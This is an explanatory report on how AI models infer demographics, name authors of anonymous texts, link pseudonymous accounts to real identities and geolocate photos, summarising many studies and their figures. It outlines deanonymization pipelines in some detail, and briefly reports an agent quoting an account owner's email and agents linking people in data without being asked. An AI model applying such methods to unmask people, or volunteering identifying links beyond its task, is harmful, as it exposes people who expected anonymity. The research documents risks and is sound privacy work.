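The model inferred a lot about country but rather little about gender or age. Some of the country cues were obvious, since Brazilians often wrote in Portuguese, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the filtering removed place names. On age, a conventional statistical classifier did almost as well as the model, with an F1 score of 0.48 against 0.51. Stronger models may infer more from the same histories.

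Zaman and Garimella compared chats with search and viewing histories for 212 of the Indian volunteers. The chats revealed the most about age, education and voting preference. Google searches revealed more about income, and YouTube searches more about religion.

### Right on average, wrong for the individual

Overall accuracy figures don't show which groups a model gets wrong most often. In Zaman and Garimella's test, the model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it didn't place any of the 59 users over 45 in the right age bracket. It got the country wrong for about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. The researchers read 600 of the model's written explanations and found that it repeatedly took technical questions as a sign of a man or a Westerner, fluent English as a sign of an American,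 and contemporary interests as a sign of someone young.

Such assumptions can improve accuracy across a population. If most people in a dataset who ask about Linux are men, answering "male" for all of them beats guessing at random, but it is wrong for every woman who asks. The model has given a weak cue roughly the right weight for the group, but it cannot identify the exceptions from that cue. A model can also give a cue the wrong weight. Fluent English, for example, is poor evidence of living in America when the candidates include millions of Nigerians and Pakistanis who write it every day.

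A model's default guess affects how quickly it seems to recognize someone. Zaman and Garimella found that the first 5% of a man's history was typically enough for a stable, correct answer about his gender, compared with 20% for a woman's. A model that guesses male until it has evidence otherwise would be right about men immediately, without using any information about them.

Dialect can mislead a model about education in the same way. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that models rated the same content as less educated and less professional when it was written in African American English instead of standard American English. A model with this bias will tend to underestimate the schooling of a graduate who writes in that dialect.

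Newer models still make stereotyped errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on three texts that ran against age stereotypes, all by writers whose ages were on record. The models misjudged who was young, their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and explaining their reasoning didn't get them to correct the mistake. The test doesn't show how common such errors are, because it used only three texts, all chosen to defy expectations.

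## Can a model name the author of a single text?

Naming the author of a text takes more information than guessing the author's age or city, because the answer has to single out one person. For decades, researchers made the task manageable by starting from a short list of suspects. They used *stylometry*, the measurement of writing style, to compare an unsigned text with samples by each suspect. This method often relies on function words such as "by" and "upon", which writers tend to use at steady rates whatever their subject. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used function words to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* essays. Hamilton used "upon" far more often than Madison, and the disputed essays rarely use it, which favours Madison. Attribution is much harder without a list. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks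 with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave news articles to an agent that ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and could search the web for possible authors. The agent's lists of 20 candidates included the right journalist for only 1.2% of the articles.

By then, some people experimenting with language models had already seen them name a writer without a list of candidates, and called the ability "truesight". They noticed it mostly in *base models*, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. janus, a pseudonymous researcher, pasted a forum comment by Gwern, a prolific essayist, into GPT-4's base model and added the words "comment by". The model gave Gwern's name a probability of about 92%. Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the same forum. After a comment by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, the model gave "Beth" only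 about 6%, behind three other names. But that was about 1,100 times the probability it gave her name after Gwern's comment, so her text had supplied about ten bits of evidence. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that models learn this ability because training rewards them for predicting the next word, and knowing who is writing helps to predict it.

### Kelsey Piper's unpublished drafts

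In April 2026 Kelsey Piper, the journalist who had tested o3 with a beach photo, tested whether AI models could identify her from her writing. She describes the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest model, named her from 125 words of an unpublished political column. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. To check that her account wasn't giving her away, she used incognito mode, had a friend repeat the test on his computer, and sent the text through the API, the interface that programmers use. FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) relays the columnist Megan McArdle's report that Claude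 named her from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel.

Piper and McArdle have both published a great deal. When Piper gave Claude passages by friends who publish little, it couldn't name the writers. Given one friend's chat messages, it guessed two other members of the same chat channel, including Piper. She concluded that people pick up verbal habits from their friends.

A reader proposed another explanation, that Claude may have learned in training that Piper likes to ask models to guess authors. That would make her a likely guess whatever the text. Piper's article doesn't report how often Claude attributes other people's writing to her, so her tests can't rule this out.

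### Testing thousands of writers

Desai and colleagues tested models on 18,677 texts by thousands of people, so their results didn't depend on one unusual writer. They first removed bylines, biographies and similar direct clues. For each text, they asked the model to list its evidence, name the author even if unsure, and state its confidence from 0 to 1. They used the API because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had named an account owner as the author in an early run and quoted that person's email address.

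A model could also name the author because it saw a signed copy of the text in training. To prevent this, the researchers used private texts and very recent ones. The largest set is 15,136 reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference that never published who wrote which review. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers, had been a program co-chair of the conference and ran this part alone, so his colleagues never saw the reviews. Six researchers also contributed 398 unpublished reviews they had written themselves.

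The other texts appeared online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model can't have trained on them. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, after the researchers had finished collecting the texts. Its main training data ends in June, but later stages of training could in principle have included some of the new texts. This concern doesn't apply to the private reviews, and Fable was at least as accurate on them as on the public texts.

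This table gives the share of texts for which each model named the right author:

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Language research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
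| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

Naming any one co-author of a paper counted as correct, which makes the task easier. Fable and DeepSeek ran at high reasoning effort and the others at medium, so part of Fable's lead over Opus may come from its higher reasoning effort.

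Accuracy varied widely within each set. Fable named 78% of the reviewers for journals in the Nature family, who are often prominent experts, although that set has only 90 reviews. On Reddit, it named the username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, compared with 2% for people with no such activity. It also did much better in a forum for C++ programmers (79%) than in one for questions about anthropology (13%). Fable's overall accuracy on Reddit was 31%, but it falls to 24% if every user counts equally, because active users contributed more of the comments.

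Asking again rarely changes the outcome. Over five runs on the Reddit comments, Fable was right every time for 25% of them and wrong every time for 63%. So for most comments, the result depends mainly on the text and its writer.

### Adding a list of suspects

An attacker often has a list of suspects. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, for example, without revealing who reviewed which paper. When the researchers gave Fable the 3,672 names on the 2020 list, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. A random guess from the list would be right less than 0.03% of the time.

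For 16% of the reviews, the reviewer had opted out of the public list, so even a perfect guesser could have scored only 84%. Fable named about nine in ten of the reviewers who were on the list. Without the list, it has to come up with the right name before it can weigh the evidence for it. The list removes that step and rules out everyone else who works on the subject.

### When to trust an answer

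A wrong name can harm an innocent person, so it matters whether a model's stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. On the public texts, 27% of Fable's answers were correct. It stated a confidence of at least 25% for about a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. That quarter therefore contains about four-fifths of its correct answers, and only about 7% of the remaining answers were correct.

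Fable is underconfident, since answers that it rates at 25% or more are usually right. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported the highest average confidence despite its poor accuracy. Anyone relying on a model's confidence therefore has to test that model first.

The 87% also depends on the base rate, the share of texts by writers the model can recognize. At the 25% threshold, Fable gave a wrong name for about 3% of all the public texts. Suppose it made such errors equally often on anonymous letters and could recognize only one letter writer in 100. For every 100 letters, it would then give about three wrong names and at most one right one, so its precision would be at most about 25%.

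### What gives a writer away

Fable named 80% of the public journal reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of those who didn't. The researchers deleted reviewers' names from the texts, but the title of a cited paper can still point to its author.

But only 106 of the 1,559 public reviews contained a self-citation, and they account for about a quarter of Fable's correct answers on that set. Comparing reviews with and without a self-citation also exaggerates its effect, because many of the reviews without one appear to be AI-written, and models can rarely name the person behind those. Leaving out the apparently AI-written reviews raised Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews without a self-citation from 12.5% to 24.6%, compared with 76.4% on reviews with one. Models are also more likely to have learned about reviewers who have papers of their own to cite.

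Longer texts contain more cues. Fable named the author for four of the 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of the 30 over 4,000 words. It also named the writer for 68% of ordinary private reviews but only 31% of the much shorter meta-reviews, which summarize other people's reviews. Only two people wrote those meta-reviews, so their styles could explain some of the difference.

A model might also name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the topic. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that a detector had labelled as human-written. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, one early in their career and one senior. In a third condition, it got the full main text and had to name an author. It named a co-author for this share of the papers:

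| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers with a co-author named |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

Knowing the general topic was therefore not enough, even with two guesses. But the extra success with the full text doesn't have to come from recognizing a style, because the main text kept its citations, and research groups tend to cite and build on their own earlier work. Desai and colleagues note that in 2003 Hill and Provost identified authors 40% to 45% of the time from citations alone. The difference between 53% and 76% is also only eight papers out of 34.

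The models' written explanations mention both style and content. Fable correctly named Caspar Kaiser, with 27% confidence, as a reviewer for *Nature Sustainability* who called himself "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and discussed whether long-run economic growth makes people happier. According to Fable's explanation, the subject narrowed the field to a few specialists, and British spelling and slightly non-native phrasing ruled out most of them. These cues can identify him together, though none would alone. For a story by Joyce Carol Oates, Fable's explanation cited her clipped sentences and her subject, and its confidence was 93%.

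Across 5,000 ICML reviews, Fable was more often right when its explanation mentioned technical reasoning or references to earlier work, and more often wrong when it discussed the review's layout. This suggests that content matters a great deal in peer reviews. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. When Claude named Piper as the author of a film review, one reason it gave was that effective altruists famously love the film. Piper has links with that movement, but she doubted the claim. By contrast, Desai and colleagues checked 5,414 factual claims in other models' explanations and found support for 96% of them. Even so, a model could have added a true claim about an author after settling on the name.

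Changing the text gives better evidence. When another model reworded texts to disguise their style but kept the content, accuracy fell in nearly every set but never to zero, so both style and content help identify the author.

### Recognizing AI authors

Models can also tell whether an AI wrote a text and often which company developed that AI. On about 36,000 documents from public datasets, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the commercial detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written English texts. In another test, 34 models from 11 companies wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Fable named the right company for 99.8% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of the texts by the other eight companies' models. It credited many of those texts to Anthropic or OpenAI, so it was right only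 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI". It attributed nearly every text by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic's Claude. That fits a report by US agencies that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's output, which could have passed on Claude's style. A model may also guess a familiar name when it doesn't recognize a writer, as Claude perhaps did with Piper's friends.

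### Where naming fails

AI assistance makes human authors much harder to name. Desai and colleagues used Pangram to sort texts into human, mixed and AI-written, and Fable's accuracy fell sharply from one group to the next:

| Pangram's label | Public journal reviews | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 45.4% | 84.8% |
| Mixed | 23.8% | 41.1% |
| AI | 3.5% | 13.3% |

Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-written, which is the main reason for Fable's low overall score on that set. The low score may partly reflect who uses AI, since better-known reviewers could be less inclined to let a model write for them. The prompt also told the models that a person had written the text, which may have made them less likely to consider how AI had changed it.

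Little-known writers remain hard to name even when they write everything themselves. Fable correctly named the writer for 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, half of those by people with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and all of those by people with more than 10,000. Knowledge from training seems to explain most of this pattern, since accuracy also rises with a model's own rating of how familiar it is with the writer.

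The test provides little evidence about very short messages. Every Reddit comment had at least 200 words of the user's own text, and the researchers chose forums where people write at length. Most replies on social media are far shorter. Piper's 125 words show that a short passage can be enough to identify a heavily published writer, but one person's drafts can't establish how often this works.

The sample is also 92% peer reviews and research papers, whose authors tend to have published under their own names on the same subjects. Someone who complains anonymously about an employer may have no signed writing online about their job. A model working from memory has little chance of naming that person, so an attacker would have to search for other traces of them.

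## Can a model link an anonymous account to a real person?

People who post under a pseudonym usually write many posts. Over several years, an account may mention a city, a degree, an employer and a few hobbies, some of which also appear on a web page under the person's real name. Anyone who connects that page to the account has identified its owner. This used to require either structured data, as in the Netflix attack, or an investigator willing to read hundreds of posts. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people from ordinary posts.

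### Searching the web for a name

Their largest test of a web-searching agent used 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who each person was. They had a model summarize each user's posts and remove anything that would lead a web search straight to the person, such as a personal website, a username or a public code repository. The model also replaced the names of projects the user had founded with vague descriptions, but it kept universities, locations, hobbies and even the names of colleagues. The agent then had to find the person online from this edited profile.

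It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Its precision was therefore 90%. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

Success depended heavily on what people wrote about. On Reddit, the agent named 13 of 25 academics and got five wrong. It named only 9 of 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn page for résumé advice, and got one wrong. Lermen and colleagues suggest that many people in the second group discussed software engineering in general terms, without mentioning employers or projects that would set them apart.

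### The scientists in Anthropic's interviews

In those tests, the researchers had to create the anonymity themselves. For a more realistic test, they used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic had redacted some identifying details.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) first picked out the 24 interviewed scientists who seemed to discuss a specific publication, then had a model search the web for each publication. The model rated seven of its matches very likely, and Li accepted six of those after comparing the interviews with the publications. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Finding the publication doesn't always reveal who was speaking, because a paper can have many authors, but some of the matches were theses,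 which have only one.

Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It proposed names for 11, but the researchers rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic record. The remaining nine were 7% of all 125 scientists. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran another agent on the same interviews and confirmed six identities. They couldn't tell whether these were the same six people Li had identified, because neither team disclosed names.

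In all three studies, the researchers had no list of the interviewees' real names, so they judged by hand whether a match was convincing. They might also have been convinced by a wrong candidate from the same small field. The counts are still good evidence that the redaction failed for some people, because the accepted matches agreed on many details, such as methods, timelines and the make-up of a team. In one of Ko and colleagues' cases, an interviewee described a research philosophy in nearly the same words as a public scholar profile.

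Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li argued that participants might reasonably have expected anonymity. For example, the interviewer's script for the general workforce group included a promise that nothing participants shared would be personally attributed to them.

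### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

An agent with a search engine is hard to study. Researchers can't see how the engine ranks pages, so they can't tell how much of the success belongs to the model. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second method that works on a fixed candidate pool. Its main test ran in the opposite direction, from a known person to an unknown account, as a stalker or an employer might. The researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users, after a model had removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the accounts. The method has four stages:

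1. **Extract.** A model reads an account's posts and writes a short biographical profile. It also summarizes each LinkedIn page.
2. **Search.** Another model converts each profile into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A program selects the 100 accounts whose embeddings are closest to that of the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model reads the 100 profiles and picks the best match, or none. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, then examines the chosen pair.
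4. **Calibrate.** GPT-5.2 states its confidence that the two profiles belong to the same person. The attacker keeps only the matches above some threshold.

This table gives the share of the 987 people whose account each version found:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 98% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style baseline | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
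| All four stages | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The last two stages double recall at 90% precision and multiply it by ten at 99%. The search version has only a crude measure of confidence, the gap between the closest and second-closest accounts. An attacker who wants fewer errors therefore has to discard most of the correct matches along with the wrong ones. GPT-5.2 can usually distinguish correct matches from wrong ones, so the full method loses far fewer of the correct ones.

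The baseline is too weak to show how much language models improved on older methods. It described each person by yes-or-no answers on 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers, whereas the Netflix attack could use thousands of films with ratings and dates. Many programmers share the same few attributes, and the baseline ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people. The increase from 4.4% to 45.1% is more informative, because both versions start from the same profiles. The 45.1% is itself a little uncertain, because Lermen and colleagues give 33.0% for the same precision and number of candidates in a separate analysis of pool size.

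### Matching one person's old and new posts

A test on Reddit separates the contribution of reasoning from that of calibration, which the LinkedIn results don't do. Lermen and colleagues split the comments of each of 5,000 users into an earlier and a later half, discarding a year of comments in between. The method had to match each earlier half to the right later half in a pool of 10,000 candidates, 5,000 of which belonged to other users.

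Here the extracted profile listed lasting traits. The model was prompted to ignore tone and temporary circumstances, so the method relied almost entirely on what people said about themselves rather than how they wrote. An invented example in the paper describes a pediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons, brews mead, plays the mandolin and has celiac disease. Her job and town alone might be enough to identify her.

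| Stages used | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style baseline | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and calibration | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Calibration adds about twice as much as reasoning at 90% precision, and about four times as much at 99%. In this test, calibration was a tournament in which a model compared two proposed matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. Fifteen rounds ranked all the matches from most to least likely. This works only for someone trying to identify thousands of people at once, because a single match has nothing to be compared with. The tournament did not help in a test on film discussions, where a weaker model compared matches that a stronger one had already rated.

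The search step passed only the 15 closest candidates to the reasoning model. For about a fifth of users, the right candidate wasn't among them, so the model could correctly identify at most about four-fifths of users.

### How much does an account have to reveal?

The film test measured how recall grows with the amount of shared information. It used 9,781 Reddit users who posted in the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones during 2024. A model converted their posts into film reviews with titles, dates and estimated ratings. The method then tried to match each person's reviews in the main forum to their reviews in the smaller ones.

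| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Overall recall was only 8.5% at 90% precision, because nearly half the users had just one film in common between the two sets. The recall figure excludes users with no film in common, so recall among everyone who posted in both places would be lower.

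These results are far below those of the original Netflix attack, in which two ratings with fairly accurate dates singled out 68% of subscribers. Reddit users rarely give a film a score, so the model had to guess one from their tone, and people may discuss a film months after they watch it. But prose can contain details that star ratings lack. In another invented example from the paper, two reviews praise the same actor, rooftop fight and neon lighting.

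### Larger pools and rarer matches

Hacker News is small compared with the largest platforms. To estimate what would happen elsewhere, Lermen and colleagues repeated the LinkedIn test with pools of different sizes and fitted a straight line to the results:

recall at 90% precision = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

By this formula, every tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points.

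| Candidate pool | All four stages | Extract and search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million (extrapolated) | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 100 million (extrapolated) | 27.4% | 0% |

Nobody has measured the values in the last two rows, and there is no theoretical reason that the line has to stay straight. Rocher and colleagues' scaling law for identification was typically off by 23 to 33 points when they extended it a thousandfold, and going from 89,000 candidates to 100 million extends the line further than that. One million is only about 11 times the largest measured pool, so the 45% estimate for one million is more credible than the 27% estimate for 100 million. For the split Reddit histories, a similar line gives about 35% recall among a million candidates, but it is extrapolated from pools of at most 10,000.

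All of these figures also depend on the person having a match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues added 5,000 Reddit users who had no match and calculated how the results would change if matches were rarer. Recall at 90% precision levelled off at about 9%, even with only one match per 10,000 people.

Recall levelled off because, when matches are that rare, a single false name among the 5,000 unmatched users would cut precision to about 4%. So the method could reach 90% precision only at thresholds where it named none of them. At those thresholds, the calculated precision doesn't depend on how rare matches are, so recall stops falling as they become rarer. The 9% is therefore roughly the share of true matches that looked more convincing than the best false match in the test. With five million unmatched users instead of 5,000, the best false match would probably look more convincing, which would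 lower recall. The 9% also excludes the tournament version, because the researchers couldn't do this calculation for it.

### Would it work on people who are trying to hide?

Someone who links to LinkedIn from a forum biography isn't trying to be anonymous, and may mention an employer or home town more freely than someone trying to hide their identity. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Splitting one account in two has a similar problem. The account's owner never meant to keep the two halves separate, while someone with a secret second account may use it for subjects they avoid on the first.

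Using a model to strip the identifiers adds more doubt, because it may have missed some and, by design, it kept colleagues' names, which can narrow a search to one team. The original biographies, with their LinkedIn links, were presumably still online while the agent searched. The models' training data may also have included Hacker News and Reddit posts.

Lermen and colleagues argue that these biases inflate recall but not the rate of false names, since a well-calibrated attacker would decline to answer when a profile contains too little information. That is plausible, but precision would still fall, because if the method finds fewer true matches and makes the same number of false ones, a larger share of its answers will be wrong.

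The interviews avoid some of these problems, because Anthropic did the redacting and the scientists hadn't published links to their own identities. The agent succeeded on 9 of 33 interviews (27%), a much lower rate than the 67% on Hacker News. Even so, scientists are unusually easy targets because they publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names, while someone who posts anonymously about a divorce may have written nothing about it under theirs.

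### Why models struggled with court rulings

Models without web access did far worse on legal documents. In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus asked several models to name the anonymized people in 7,673 rulings by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which agreed to check the answers. Only two small models trained on Swiss legal texts succeeded, and they identified just one person. The researchers gave GPT-4 only 50 rulings, and it consistently replied that the person wasn't named in the text. They suspected that OpenAI's privacy training caused this, so the result doesn't show what GPT-4 could have inferred.

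GPT-4 was much better at naming the subjects of Wikipedia biographies with the names masked than at naming people in the rulings. For 71% of the biographies, at least one of its five guesses matched part of the name, a lenient standard under which "Max Orwell" counts as correct for George Orwell. Still, the contrast makes sense, because a model is more likely to have learned about someone with a long Wikipedia page than about a defendant who appeared in a few local news stories.

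Another experiment supports this explanation. Nyffenegger and colleagues found seven rulings in which they could identify the person by combining news articles. No model could name any of the seven people from memory. The researchers then built a system that searched about 1,700 articles for relevant passages and passed them to GPT-4. It identified five of the seven people, though it gave the full name only once. The researchers had gathered the relevant articles by hand, partly by searching for the people's names, so they had already done much of the work of identifying them. An agent that can find such articles itself might do far better than the models of 2023 did from memory.

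### Linking anonymous documents to each other

An attacker can also learn something by finding out which anonymous documents have the same author, even without a name. Lirui Zhang and Huishuai Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, did this with 147,367 anonymous peer reviews from three years of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Given one review, their method looks for others by the same person:

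1. A program compares embeddings and keeps the 2,000 most similar reviews.
2. It divides these at random into groups of ten, and a model picks the two in each group that are most likely to share the author.
3. The winners go into new groups, and this repeats until no more than 20 reviews remain.
4. The program runs the whole tournament five times with different groups and adds up the scores. Later rounds count for more.

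Repeating the tournament makes it less likely that one bad judgment will eliminate a true match. In a test on blog posts, scoring all the candidates in a single round with no eliminations cut the share of searches that placed a true match in the top five from 74% to 40%.

On the ICLR reviews, the method put another review by the same person in its top five for 28% of searches and in its top 20 for 44%. Random guessing would succeed about 0.03% and 0.13% of the time. But the method's percentages come from only 25 searches by nine volunteers, who checked the lists for their own reviews, so 44% is 11 searches. The method always returns a list, even when the pool contains nothing else by that author. Lermen and colleagues' method can decline to answer, which matters far more when a wrong match could harm someone.

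The success rates on blogs (94% in the top 20) and on emails from the energy company Enron (88%) are higher but less impressive, because a search could succeed by finding any of nine other posts by the same blogger, or any of 49 other emails by the same sender. A random list of 20 emails would include one by the right person about a tenth of the time.

Topic may also explain part of a model's success at identifying reviewers, since a reviewer tends to get papers on similar subjects every year. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticizes earlier studies for using broad candidate pools, in which most people can be ruled out by topic. It reports that models can still detect signs of authorship when all the candidates are experts in closely related fields.

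### Later tests

Ko and colleagues gave agents 1,000 Netflix records and a few ratings with deliberate errors, and asked which record the ratings came from. With eight ratings, GPT-5 was right 99.0% of the time, and a version of the original algorithm 98.3% to 98.8%. With only two ratings, GPT-5 scored 79.2%, the algorithm 56.0% and Claude 4.5 53.3%. The algorithm's score rises to 60.2% if it allows for dates that are off by 21 days, the size of the errors the researchers introduced. So an agent's main advantage on tidy data is that nobody has to write the algorithm, although a good model can also be more accurate with very few ratings.

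Free text again gave mixed results. Ko and colleagues selected 40 promising search histories from the logs that AOL, an internet company, released in 2006, and confirmed an identity for 10 of them. Their agent identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. The researchers could check this answer because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 people. They chose both sets for their revealing content, so the results don't show how often an ordinary user is identifiable.

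Agents sometimes link records without being asked to. In another test by Ko and colleagues, an agent received a harmless question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more, and two small tables that had one person in common. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%.

Once an attacker has a name, an agent can find out much more about the person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues had agents answer intrusive questions about the family, relationships and location of consenting volunteers. The agents did as well as professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026) that the agents cost $16 and the investigators nearly $300.

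The team also produced longer dossiers on about 140 people, at around $100 each, and 89 of them read their own. They rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and 80% found something that surprised them. These people knew the truth about themselves, so their ratings are better evidence than a researcher's judgment of an anonymous interview. One volunteer thought no website listed his home address, but the agent worked it out from his family's email domain, which combined an abbreviation of the street name with the house number.

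## How closely can a model locate a photograph?

People who never post their address may still post photos of their street or garden. A model's guess at where such a photo was taken reveals only the region if it is off by 100 km, but it can lead someone to the front door if it is off by 100 metres.

### From photo databases to general models

In 2008, Hays and Efros published im2gps, an early geolocation program that searched a large database of photos with known coordinates for the closest matches to a new photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) explains that this method works well for landmarks but struggles on a global scale because many distant places look alike. PlaNet (2016) instead divided the Earth into map cells and trained a neural network to pick the right one. With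 large cells, even a correct choice can be far from the true spot, but many small cells contain too few training photos to learn from. PIGEON, a Stanford system, also used map cells and built more geographical knowledge into the training. It beat a professional GeoGuessr player. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, the computer scientist Daniel Kang cited that result to argue that later successes shouldn't surprise anyone.

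Those programs could only locate photos. General-purpose vision-language models can do this too, and Grainge and colleagues note that these models have sometimes been more accurate than the specialised systems.

### Alexander's six pictures

o3's explanation of how it located Piper's beach mentioned tan sand, medium surf, an American-looking kite and the grey skies of a Californian winter. Thousands of beaches have most of these features, so Scott Alexander wanted to rule out cheating. He took one picture from Google Street View and five from his own old photos, none of which were online. To remove hidden location data, he took a screenshot of each picture, pasted it into a drawing program and saved it as a new file. He also flipped the pictures left to right, which makes them harder to match with Street View. Only one of the personal photos came from within a thousand miles of where he was,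 so his network address was little help.

This table gives o3's first guess for each picture, as reported in Astral Codex Ten. The last four errors are straight-line distances calculated from the place names.

| Picture | True location | o3's first guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | West of Muleshoe, Texas | about 180 km |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Trail above Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep | a few km |
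| Dorm room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University | about 3,400 km |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest | about 3,100 km |
| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi, India | about 1,800 km |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota | about 840 km |

o3 did much better on the empty plain than on the house, although the photo of the house contains far more detail. Detail helps only if it differs from place to place. When Alexander looked up the street that o3 had named in Minnesota, it looked uncannily like his old neighbourhood. Suburbs like that exist across the American Midwest, while the world has few plains that are so flat and have that kind of grass. o3 also gave a sensible estimate of its own uncertainty about the house. It put the chance that the house was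 within 15 km of its guess at only about 40%, and gave Michigan and neighbouring Ontario about 10%.

Two of the other misses were better than their distances suggest. For the dorm room, o3 offered Ohio State only as a typical example of a large American campus, but it correctly dated the photo to between 2000 and 2007, partly from the graininess of the image. For the river, it had ranked the Mekong lower because dams now trap the silt that used to make the water brown. When Alexander told it the photo was from 2008, the Mekong became its first choice, but it placed the photo near Phnom Penh, about 1,100 km from the correct location.

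The Nepal picture is the most impressive of the six, but a commenter called Rappatoni argued that it was easier to locate than it looks. There is a well-trodden path behind the flag, and people who carry a flag up a high, stony mountain to photograph it are quite likely to be near Everest. Everest Base Camp is about 3.3 km north-east of Gorak Shep, almost exactly where o3's guess pointed. Alexander replied that o3 had reasoned about the trail to the base camp, which passes close to the true spot, and not about the camp itself. Rappatoni's point about the prior is still a good one, because once o3 had recognised high Himalayan terrain, the flag and the path made this famous trekking route a natural guess, and o3 didn't have to work out the location from the rocks alone.

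### What happened when other people tried

Many readers ran their own tests, with much less consistent results. A reader called Disordered Fermion used the same prompt as Alexander on ten personal photos and removed the hidden data in the same way. o3 came within about 3 km on four of them, in two cases only after being asked to be more specific. On three others it was between 230 and 760 km off. In the last three, it placed a New Jersey theme park in southern California, Buffalo in South Wales, and central Illinois in Japan, which is an error of 10,500 km. The median error over the ten photos is about 255 km, but this is not very representative because o3 tended to be either very close or very far off.

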